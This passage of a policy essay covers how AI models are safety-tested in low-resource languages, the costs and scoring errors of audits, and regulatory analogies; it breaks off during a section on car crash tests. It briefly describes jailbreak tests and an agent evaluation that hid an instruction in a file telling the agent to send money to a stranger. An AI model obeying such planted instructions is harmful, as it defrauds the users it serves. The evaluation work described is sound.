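A company that wanted to test its model in Khmer would find few tests to use. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a study for Microsoft Research by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), covers 51 public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks drew on 242 datasets and included 219 languages, but 82 of these appeared in only one benchmark, so if a model does well in one of those 82, nobody can check the result against a second benchmark.

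Tests in low-resource languages also cover far fewer kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, including maths, coding and summarising. The 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three, often translation or judging whether a text is positive or negative.

Safety tests are especially scarce. In their survey, Uppadhyay and colleagues count each pairing of a dataset with a language as one entry. They write that about 25 of roughly 2,400 entries concern safety or toxic language, but the percentages in their chart imply closer to 100. On either count, low-resource languages have almost no such entries. The survey covers a selection of public benchmarks, so it can't show what companies test in private.

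A group of researchers can give a language good tests even when companies have little commercial reason to. Swahili appears in at least 19 of the benchmarks, as do Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Across all regions, 56% of entries were translations from English, but sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of material written directly in local languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues credit projects that built tests specifically for African languages, such as IrokoBench and MasakhaNER. These projects mostly tested ability rather than harm.

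Money doesn't explain it either, at least for large companies. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports on a study by the Chinese company Alibaba, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), which examined 2,024 non-English datasets from 2021 to 2024. The study put the total cost of developing benchmarks in those years at just over $11 million, which would be about $5,400 per dataset. A good medical test would cost more, because doctors would have to write and grade the questions. The estimate doesn't include the cost of fixing the model.

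Companies can hire speakers of many languages. In three weeks, the Indian company Karya carried out 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages for Microsoft. If Karya spread them evenly, each model got 300 evaluations per language. A serious safety test in one language would need about that many requests.

Specialists who speak these languages are harder to find. To judge whether an answer in Zulu would help someone grow a dangerous virus, a tester needs to know both Zulu and microbiology. A company can translate the answer into English for a microbiologist, but a mistranslated quantity or chemical name could change the microbiologist's verdict.

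### Where safety researchers look

Companies often reuse tests that academics have published, so the languages academics study tend to be cheaper to test. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024.

English-only papers outnumbered papers on other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, which has more than a billion speakers. Just over half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily mistake a finding about English for one about models in general.

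Part of that growing lead reflects the growth of the whole field. The review also ends before most of the recent work on Indian, African and Korean languages and leaves out research published elsewhere. Still, Yong and colleagues found a similar pattern in companies' reports. Of 24 leading models with published system reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described both safety training and red teaming in several languages.

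### What Facebook spent outside the United States

AI companies don't publish their safety spending by language, but leaked documents give some figures for Facebook. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to American authorities, and news organisations obtained copies. According to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald, Facebook gave the United States 87% of its 2020 budget for developing software that detects misinformation and the rest of the world 13%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* (2021) cites another internal summary from 2020, which gives a split of 84% to 16% for efforts against misinformation.

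The United States and Canada together had only about a tenth of Facebook's daily users at the time. On either split, Facebook spent more than 40 times as much per American user as per user elsewhere. However, 2020 was a presidential election year in the United States, and software that detects misinformation in English can also be useful in Nigeria or Britain. Low revenue can't be the whole explanation, because the "Rest of World" category included France and Italy. Facebook also faced more pressure from politicians and journalists in its home country.

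Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook sorted countries into tiers for election protection. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. Five countries, including Germany and Indonesia, got most of the same resources, and another 22 got fewer. In all other countries, Facebook reviewed election material only if its moderators passed it on. Facebook had placed Ethiopia and Myanmar in its highest risk category in 2020, but it had no software to detect misinformation in either country. It also had none to detect hate speech in Ethiopia, which was at war.

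Facebook's human rights director, Miranda Sissons, told Platformer that the company followed United Nations principles, under which businesses prioritize harms by their scale, their severity and whether the business can remedy them. She added that Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70 languages, while the United Nations worked in six. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the company had made progress and had hired more people with experience of Myanmar and Ethiopia. In its overall reply, Facebook said it had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it.

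Setting priorities by severity is reasonable, and Facebook needed about a year to build hate speech software for a new priority country. But a company can judge severity only from the harms it knows about. An internal report on anti-Muslim content in India said that much of it was "never flagged or actioned" without software for Hindi and Bengali. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had five million users, even the pages explaining how to report hate speech were badly translated, according to the NZ Herald.

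A company that spends little on a language receives few reports in it, which can then seem to justify continuing to spend little. In the formula, *p* is low partly because of the company's earlier decisions. The problem could be worse for chatbots. Other people can see a hateful Facebook post and complain about it, but often only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may not know it is wrong.

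### Growth, customers and competitors

Companies have several commercial reasons to improve their models in neglected languages, and these are strongest in India. The country had about 19% of the users of leading AI assistant apps in 2025, compared with 10% for the United States, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's annualised revenue in India had doubled in four months, according to LexisNexis' *Anthropic’s revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei*. India was already the second-largest market for its Claude models.

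Free users are also becoming more valuable. ChatGPT's ads once appeared only in the United States, but OpenAI now offers them in more than 40 countries and has opened its self-service system to advertisers in India, the Middle East and North Africa. Revenue per user still lags far behind. TechRepublic's *India's App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* puts revenue across all types of apps in India at about 3 cents per download in early 2026, compared with more than 20 cents in Southeast Asia and Latin America. But in-app spending in India had grown by a third in a year.

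A company's growth in a country doesn't guarantee that it will protect speakers of that country's languages. India was Facebook's largest growth market when the company lacked software for Hindi and Bengali, the Associated Press reported in an article on the PBS website. Growth can also come from customers who work in English. Much of Anthropic's success in India comes from its coding product, and Indian programmers commonly work in English, so these sales give the company little reason to test its models in Santali.

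Large business customers have more bargaining power than individual users. OpenAI has agreements with the Tata Group, which plans to give ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of employees, and with consumer companies such as the payments firm PhonePe. A payments firm whose assistant gives customers wrong instructions in Telugu will get the complaints and can pass them to its supplier. But it will care most about errors that affect payments, and may never ask how the underlying model responds to a suicidal teenager.

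Bad publicity can change what a company does, but often only after people have been hurt. Facebook promised to invest more in other languages after critics blamed it for helping to spread the hatred behind the 2017 atrocities in Myanmar. A few years later it still lacked basic tools in Ethiopia.

Competition may force a company to act sooner. China Daily's *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026) describes a model for ten languages, including Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, from the Chinese company iFlytek, and an Arabic model that Huawei launched in Cairo. It also presents DeepSeek's open model as a cheap option for African developers. If customers in Malaysia can switch to a model that understands Malay better, American companies have a reason to improve theirs. But the article, which comes from state media, covers languages, prices and speech recognition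 accuracy, and gives no results for harmful requests. Companies that compete on those terms could make their models more fluent without making them safer.

Local researchers can test open-weight models freely and repair them with small adjustments, though Banerjee and colleagues note that many researchers in the Global South have little computing power or labelled data. But the original developer has even less financial reason to test its model for people who run a downloaded copy, because it may earn nothing from them and may never hear about their injuries.

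### Tests of usefulness and tests of safety

Most of the language tests that companies have added for commercial reasons, like OpenAI's IndQA, measure usefulness. Karya advertises evaluations of a model's reasoning and creativity, whether its language sounds acceptable, and whether the model invents facts. Checking for invented facts helps safety, because a made-up drug dose is dangerous, but none of these tests shows whether a model refuses a harmful request.

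A customer can tell within minutes that a chatbot writes clumsy Tamil, but may use it for years without learning that it would explain how to poison someone. Competition therefore rewards fluency more reliably than safety. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) argues that even when providers invest in new languages, the safety work often comes later and uses translated data, fewer human raters and less red teaming.

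Weapons and major cyberattacks are an exception, because an attack planned in any language could bring a company lawsuits, investigations and new laws in its richest markets. That may explain why the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers these dangers. The Forum, an industry body, wants these tests to reflect local conditions and threats, which a translated English test may not do.

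For everyday harms, cheaper testing may do more than competition to get companies to test more languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) automatically tests models in up to 200 languages and publishes an updated ranking. It covers translation, maths, reasoning and answering questions, and one of its datasets, TruthfulQA, checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. A similar system could test how models respond to harmful requests and medical questions in each language.

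If automation cut the total cost of testing and fixing the model in Hausa from $200,000 to $4,000, the expected saving of $5,000 would justify the work even without a law. Automated tests alone are unlikely to cut the cost that far, because the company would still have to pay to fix the problems they found. The tests also need a program to grade the answers, and one that handles Hausa poorly may miss the same mistakes as the model it is testing.

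## Who can check AI models in the Global South?

Researchers and community groups in the Global South can already write good tests of AI models in their own languages, and paying native speakers to score the answers costs little. Getting access to the internals of a closed model is much harder, and almost none of these testers can make a provider fix the problems they find.

### An audit from start to finish

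An audit is a test by someone other than the provider. For example, a team in Nairobi might audit a popular chatbot to find out how often it gives dangerous advice in Swahili about medicines in pregnancy.

A team checking an AI model first has to decide which mistakes to look for, so it needs people who see the results of bad advice, such as midwives. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues interviewed 14 civil-society organisations before anyone wrote a question for Samiksha, an Indian evaluation suite described in their paper of the same name. The organisations received no payment, which limits how much time a small charity can give. Each organisation also tends to name the problems it already works on, so a team should ask several. Universities can fill some of the gaps. According to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), the AI4Bharat lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is working on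 tests for harms such as one-time-password scams in India.

Native speakers then write the questions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the Samiksha pilot, in which 15 people wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was whether papaya leaves cure dengue, and another was whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A translated American test would probably not include either. The writers still needed coaching, because some stayed too close to the examples they were given. After seeing a sample question about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites.

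The Nairobi team can buy the same access to a closed model as any software company and record its answers, but it can't inspect the filters or test a version without safeguards. Testing also gives the provider the team's questions, which it could train on. Bhat and colleagues used mostly open models for this reason. If the team tries to make the model misbehave, the provider may close its account. Bhatia and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith testers, but that protection depends on each company's goodwill. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, but those evaluators don't have to know Swahili.

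Running the test is cheap if the provider's servers run the model. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, which cost $15 at 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. Testers who run a large open model themselves need a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, slightly more than ten specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. A university without such chips would have to rent them or test a compressed copy, which may behave differently.

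After people or programs have scored the answers, the team needs to publish the model's name and version, the number of questions, and the rates of dangerous answers and needless refusals. It may want to keep some questions secret to reuse them. Then it has to persuade the provider to fix the model, and test the new version with fresh questions to see whether the fix worked. A ministry that bought the chatbot could require this in its contract, while a university team can only ask for it.

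### How automated scoring goes wrong

Many testers use a second AI model to grade the answers. This "judge" receives the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and returns a label such as "acceptable". If it handles Swahili poorly, it can miss a wrong dose in a Swahili answer. It can also mislabel an answer even when it handles the language well.

An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models or develop ways to test them, compared an AI judge with human scorers in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed on no more than 5% in Swahili, so a language with less text doesn't always get worse scoring. Different institutes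 scored different languages, and some may have been stricter than others, which could explain part of the variation.

The judge most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One question was whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained how to store the hair and added that the user should consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human scorer rejected it because it helped the user invade the man's privacy.

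Errors like this can reverse a comparison between languages. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a harmful share of

*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in English and in Swahili, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in each language. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in English but only half in Swahili, it flags 10.8% of English answers and 6.8% of Swahili answers, so the model looks much safer in Swahili.

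A team can correct for this if people also score a sample of the answers. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*), which for Swahili is (6.8 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2) = 10%. But a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 30 harmful ones, so the estimate of the share of harmful answers the judge catches would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To narrow this, the team would need to score many more answers or look specifically for harmful ones.

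Judges do better when the task is simple. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a judge only had to decide whether a model had refused. Native speakers checked 320 of its labels in each of five Indian languages and agreed almost perfectly in four. In Telugu, they disagreed with 68 labels, or 21%. In all 68 cases, the judge recorded a refusal where the native speaker saw the model comply, which made the models look safer than they were. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements. The native speakers could see the judge's label before deciding, so true agreement may be somewhat lower in all five languages.

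It is harder to score whether a model understood a patient than whether it refused to answer. *Script Gap* (2025) used a judge to assess whether a medical model had understood messages in Indian languages typed in Roman letters, as many people type them on their phones. The judge agreed with human annotators 95% of the time in Hindi and 75% in Nepali. But there were only 20 messages per language, so the true figure for Nepali could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

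The quality of advice is even harder to check. In the Samiksha pilot, the scores of two AI judges had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with people's scores. The judges gave nearly every answer top marks, which left little variation to compare and is a serious fault in a scorer. Adding more judges may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 42 AI judges with about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages and concludes that when judges agree with each other, it doesn't mean they agree with people.

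In the full Samiksha study, the judges' and people's rankings of models had a Kendall correlation of 0.27. If no models tie, this means they agreed on which of two models was better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judges ranked GPT-5 first, while people who scored one answer at a time ranked it last of 14 models, which Bhat and colleagues call a paradox. These people complained of jargon, wordiness and advice that didn't fit India. But human rankings also depend on how testers ask the question, and people who compared two answers side by side ranked GPT-5 near the top. The one-at-a-time scores were also close, with only 0.25 points on a three-point scale between the best model and the worst.

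Automated judges can improve when they are shown examples that people have already scored. When Bhat and colleagues did this with two judges, one judge's agreement with people rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in the automated ranking. Translating answers into English before scoring them may also help. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which this method detected toxic language better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. But a translator can get a dose wrong, so a medical audit would still need someone to check the original.

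### What human scoring costs

The Samiksha pilot paid workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 rupees (about 23 US cents) for each answer they scored. At that rate, having two people score each of the Nairobi team's 3,000 answers would cost the team about $1,400, plus training, coordinators and software.

These workers were native speakers but not doctors. In the pilot they found it hard to judge whether medical answers were correct, so the full study asked them how much they would trust each answer instead. But people can trust a confident answer that gives the wrong dose, so the Nairobi team would need doctors or pharmacists who read Swahili well. If each charges $30 an hour and takes six minutes per answer, two opinions on every answer would cost $18,000. Native speakers and an AI judge could sort the answers first and pass on only those that mention a drug or a dose, which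 would save much of that money.

At a larger scale, automation is hard to avoid. Samiksha included 150,000 human assessments and 1.6 million automated ones. Having people do the automated assessments at 20 rupees each would have cost about $370,000.

### Testing bodies and their powers

Government bodies that employ people to test AI models generally have no power over foreign providers. Some regulators do have legal powers, but they have few people who can test a model.

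| Country | Body | Role | Power over a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 | Works through universities and other research partners | Advisory |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, the country's AI safety institute since 2024 | Leads international tests and develops methods | Advisory |
| Kenya | Government office in the international network since 2024 | Contributes test tasks and Swahili speakers | None through the network |
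| Brazil | ANPD, the data protection authority | Enforces privacy law | Can demand information and stop a company from using personal data |

Singapore is a rich country, but it organises much of the testing for its poorer neighbours. Its centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology, not only AI. India's cabinet approved a national AI programme of about 104 billion rupees in March 2024 and set aside about 205 million rupees ($2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total, for "safe and trusted AI". The British body that later became the UK AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million.

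A regulator's legal power can matter more than its skill at testing models. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened it with daily fines. Meta agreed to inform users better and make opting out easier, and ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August. ANPD didn't need to test a model, because Meta had announced the practice in its privacy policy. Kenya's data protection commissioner can also investigate companies. But these powers cover personal data, so neither authority could easily use them to demand test results on a model's answers about malaria drugs.

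Universities and civil-society groups do much of the checking of AI models in African and Indian languages. Lemofouet's team includes researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, Bayero University Kano and the University of Pretoria. In India, Karya, which recruited the native speakers for Samiksha, lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its clients. An organisation that depends on AI companies for income has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, though this doesn't show that Karya favours its clients. Separate funding for audits would reduce the conflict of interest.

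### The international network's joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint test before a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the test as a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes.

The second test compared a judge with human scorers. Kenya was the only developing country among the participants listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into each of nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are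 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and no language fell more than about 15 points behind. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaks worked best, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them safely.

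Some translated prompts made little sense in their new setting. Most Telugu speakers live in India, but one Telugu prompt was about whether a man in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model answered with a muddled story about a film star. Canada's institute scored the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. It found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, and they warn that most results come from a single run and few scorers.

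Vij and colleagues don't disclose which model got which results. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, but a Kenyan hospital can't tell from the report which model to avoid. The report offers developers "potential learnings" but includes no promise from any developer to change its model. The companies have noticed the test, which the Frontier Model Forum cites in its guidance on multilingual evaluations. The citation could influence future tests, but it isn't evidence that any model is safer.

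*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third test, which studied agents, models that can use tools such as email and banking software. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, now including Hindi, and another covered cyberattacks. Some fraud and leak tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others gave it an innocent job, such as reading a file, but hid an instruction in the file to send money to a stranger.

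Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. These were about 6% of the 158 tasks in the datasets that Seah and colleagues list. Most of the rest came from existing English tests. No Indian institution took part in the second or third test, although both included Telugu.

According to a second-hand summary by OwnYourAI, the better agent passed 57% of tasks in English and 32% in Swahili, and the two AI judges disagreed with people on 26% and 32% of tasks. The pass rates measure competence as well as safety. An agent also fails a harmless task if it refuses or can't use the tools, so a 32% pass rate doesn't mean it did something harmful in the other 68% of tasks. The disagreement rates suggest that scoring an agent's whole series of actions is harder than scoring a single answer. Singapore and South Korea have since tested how agents leak data during ordinary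 work, and Singapore AISI (2026) again warns that automated and human scores may be inconsistent.

Seah and colleagues don't name the developers either, calling the agents Model A and Model B. Anonymity may make companies and governments more willing to cooperate, but it also removes most of the public pressure that could lead to a fix.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in AI models. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that more than 50 people took part in person and over 300 online. They used English and their own languages to test versions of Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, which was built in Singapore for Southeast Asia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming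 Challenge Evaluation Report* names the four models, so readers know which companies to question.

Before the challenge, participants helped choose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends such consultation when deciding what counts as harmful, because an insult in one country may be an ordinary remark in another. Participants asked everyday questions and got stereotyped answers in both English and regional languages. The results are useful examples, but they can't show how often ordinary users would see such answers, because participants were trying to produce them.

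IMDA wanted the findings to help developers improve their models. All four models have newer versions, but training changes many things at once. If a later Claude produces fewer stereotypes in Thai, the challenge may not be the reason. Finding out would require the developer to say what it changed, or IMDA to repeat the same test on successive versions.

According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI apps in the 2026 challenge. It involved more countries, but its subject had changed, so it couldn't show whether the stereotypes from 2024 had gone.

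### AILuminate in other languages

MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, and its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. It released AILuminate, a set of tests for 12 kinds of hazard, in English in December 2024 and in French two months later. It planned to add Chinese and Hindi next. AILuminate grades models from "poor" to "excellent", and MLCommons keeps some of the questions secret so that developers can't train on all of them.

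The safety institutes' second joint test took 400 of its 699 prompts from AILuminate, so the institutes translated at least some of those 400 into Swahili, Malay, Telugu and other languages. They published the translations for anyone to use, but developers can now train models on them.

A grade gives a developer a clearer target than a long report, and customers can ask for it in a contract. But a provider that raises its grade may have improved only its model's responses to the kinds of requests that AILuminate contains. A single grade for each language also doesn't show how a model handles questions about malaria drugs, or which harms matter most in a particular country. No public case links a change in a leading model to an AILuminate result in a language of the Global South.

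### Samiksha

Samiksha has 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in Indian English and ten other Indian languages. Bhatia and colleagues credit community health workers with helping to build it, but the Samiksha papers mainly describe contributions from civil-society groups, paid native speakers and, later, 11 experts in workshops. One of the groups in the pilot did report that health workers preferred shorter answers than patients did.

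Health was the hardest subject for the 14 models that people scored. Health experts warned against chatbots recommending yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened patients may choose the remedy and delay treatment. Some errors came from assuming the wrong country. When a Bengali speaker asked about paid leave for training, one model cited the labour law of Bangladesh. The testers hadn't given a location, so the model should have asked for one.

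These findings concern safety, but Samiksha has no systematic test of harmful requests, and doctors didn't check most of the medical answers.

Samiksha comes closest to influencing a named developer. Anthropic expects the Indian evaluations it is building with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, two of Samiksha's creators, to "inform how we improve future models". Anthropic has already improved its models with better training data in ten Indian languages, but the evaluations can't have caused that project, which began before them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* mentions "signals from AI labs" that the approach is useful, but doesn't name a model that anyone changed. It also reports interest from Brazil and Uganda, and says a small version in Sri Lanka found major gaps.

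### Sharing testers between countries

Neighbouring countries with few specialists could share them. Southeast Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up a regional AI safety network, and observers from the region's working group on AI attended the 2026 challenge in Singapore. An East African centre could maintain one collection of Swahili test questions for Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, with additions for each country's laws and medicines. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that civil-society groups working on similar types of language cooperate. For example, researchers in Nigeria and Vietnam could work together on tonal languages, in which pitch changes a word's meaning.

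The United Nations is open to nearly every country, including those outside the network of safety institutes. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess research on AI. The panel doesn't test models, so it could use results from African testers but couldn't replace them. UN money for training and computing would help more, if some of it paid for scoring and repeat tests after the first workshop.

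In September 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that the BRICS countries create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). BRICS includes Brazil, India, China, Russia, Ethiopia, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa, so its members could supply speakers of Portuguese, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic, Javanese and Zulu. These countries also have many of the users that American providers want.

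A testing body with China and Russia as members would have difficulty being independent, because China is home to major developers. American companies would probably refuse to give it special access to their closed models. It could still test open models and buy ordinary access to many closed ones, which would be enough to audit medical advice. Companies would have less reason to object if South Africa or Brazil ran the tests under its own law and published the methods.

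### Local auditors or a shared centre?

Local auditors know which harms to look for and can notice when an answer is fluent but wrong for the place. They can also return to the same hospital a year later to see whether the model's advice has improved. But a small team may know little about biology or hacking, and its results may be hard to compare with those of teams that used different questions. Local control also carries a political risk, because a government's auditors might count criticism of the president as a harm and press the provider to make the model refuse to produce it.

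A central body can hire specialists, keep dangerous questions secret and negotiate with providers on everyone's behalf. Singapore's digital ministry defended its common method by saying that "no one party can accomplish that alone". But central testing can leave local partners mostly translating and scoring questions that others chose. Kenya's ten tasks improved on the previous test, but the other 148 still came from elsewhere.

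The better arrangement depends on the harm. For biological weapons and major cyberattacks, the science is much the same everywhere and few people should see the test questions, so a central team with trusted translators makes sense. For medicine, law and local fraud, people in each country should choose the questions and have the final say on the scores. A central team could still supply the software, rent the computers and check the statistics.

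Both kinds of testing would have more effect if providers agreed in advance to reply publicly within, say, 90 days and to let the same testers check any fix. A provider could still decline to change the model, but it would have to explain why. Without such an agreement, the Nairobi team could spend $20,000 on a careful audit and never learn whether anyone at the company had read it.

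## Should a regulator answer for safety abroad, and how could it?

The Nairobi team can't make a provider respond to its audit. The European Commission has more power over the provider, but Kenyans have no vote on how it uses that power. Medicines, pesticides and cars have raised the same problem for decades, with very different results.

### Medicines: an opinion that other countries can use

A company may have little reason to seek European approval for a medicine against a disease that is rare in Europe, and the countries that need the medicine may have few specialists to assess it. Since 2004, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been able to assess such medicines for use abroad. The EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* explains the procedure, now called EU-M4all.

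1. A company asks for an assessment of a medicine for a priority disease such as malaria or HIV. The EMA decides with the World Health Organization (WHO) whether it qualifies.
2. European experts apply the same scientific standards as they do to medicines for Europe, but weigh the benefits and risks for the people who will take this one. Experts from the WHO and the target countries take part.
3. The EMA publishes its opinion, and each country decides for itself whether to authorise the medicine.

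The second step can change the conclusion. A malaria vaccine has almost no benefit for a child in Finland but could save a child in Malawi, so a side effect that would rule it out in Finland may be acceptable in Malawi.

Harvey (2025), in *Understanding EU-M4all*, counts 18 medicines with an opinion and about 400 national authorisations in more than 115 countries. Some of those countries might have authorised the medicines without the opinion. Regulators from eight countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, joined the assessment of the HIV drug lenacapavir. The assessment took 120 days instead of the usual 210.

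But 18 opinions in 21 years is not many, and companies have since withdrawn or surrendered seven of them. Pink Sheet's *EMA 'Disappointed' With Use Of Art. 58 Procedure For Non-EU Drugs* reports that companies used the procedure only eight times in its first decade. They normally pay the same fees as for a European authorisation.

A similar procedure for AI would suit medical advice. European testers could supply the statistics and computers, while Kenyan doctors decided whether a chatbot that makes some mistakes is still better than no advice. However, a drug company applies because it usually can't sell a medicine without each country's approval. A chatbot provider can offer its model in Kenya without approval, so the request would probably have to come from Kenya's government. A provider might also replace its model before a 120-day assessment ended, whereas a medicine stays the same for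 years. Testers would have to keep their questions and rerun them on each new version.

### Pesticides: asking for consent and getting no reply

The EU bans many pesticides on its own farms but lets companies make and export them. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a United Nations treaty, the exporting country warns the importing country about a hazardous chemical, and the importing country decides whether to accept it, a procedure called "prior informed consent". EU law applies this procedure to many more chemicals than the treaty does.

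According to the European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2025), importing countries answered only 58% of the 7,233 requests for explicit consent that EU countries handled from 2020 to 2022. If an importing country doesn't reply within 60 days, the exporter's national authority can waive the consent requirement under certain conditions. Companies asked for 1,328 waivers in those years, up from 571 in the previous three years.

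Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025) reports that companies planned to export 122,000 tonnes of banned pesticides in 2024, 50% more than in 2018. Well over half was bound for low- and middle-income countries. Much of the growth came from new European bans, after which companies kept selling abroad what they could no longer sell at home. The figures therefore show that a ban in Europe did little for farmworkers elsewhere, but not that exports became more toxic.

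One of the chemicals is cyanamide, which the EU banned from farms in 2008 because of the danger to people who spray it. Its German manufacturer, Alzchem, told Unearthed that its local distributors train users. Workers in South African vineyards said they had received no training.

In 2020 the European Commission promised to end the production of banned chemicals for export. It dropped the plan in June 2026, according to foodwatch's *EU Commission abandons ban on exports of non-approved pesticides* (2026), partly because buyers could get similar or worse chemicals elsewhere. PAN Europe's *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports* quotes a spokesperson saying a ban could "simply shift production outside the EU". That may be true, but the Commission has not published the impact assessment it began in 2023, so outsiders can't check how much of the trade would move.

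A provider that offers a model in Nigeria knowing that its safeguards fail in Hausa is in much the same position as an exporter of cyanamide, which the EU has banned. The EU studied cyanamide before banning it, but a model's failure rate in Hausa is unknown until someone measures it. If providers had to warn other countries only about known faults, they could avoid the duty by not testing.

Consent would also work badly for chatbots. Customs officers can't stop a chatbot at the border, and ministries that already leave chemical notices unanswered would get another notice with every new model. The Commission's argument about substitutes is weaker for AI, though. Barring a provider from serving Kenya might push users towards a worse model, but requiring it to fix the model it already offers there would not.

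### Cars: publicity and then local law

In 2013 Global NCAP, a non-profit that crash-tests cars, tested five Indian models. Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE* records what followed. A Nissan executive called the tests "absurd", and India's car industry association accused the testers of "scaremongering". A year later, after meetings with Global NCAP, Nissan's Datsun brand agreed to use better steel and fit front airbags in the GO, which had scored zero stars. By then Toyota had made airbags standard in India, and it reported 19% higher sales eight months after the change.

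The tests also showed differences between markets. In 2017 the basic Renault Duster scored zero stars in India. A version with a driver's airbag got three, one fewer than the same model had earned in Latin America, because Renault had fitted a smaller airbag in India.

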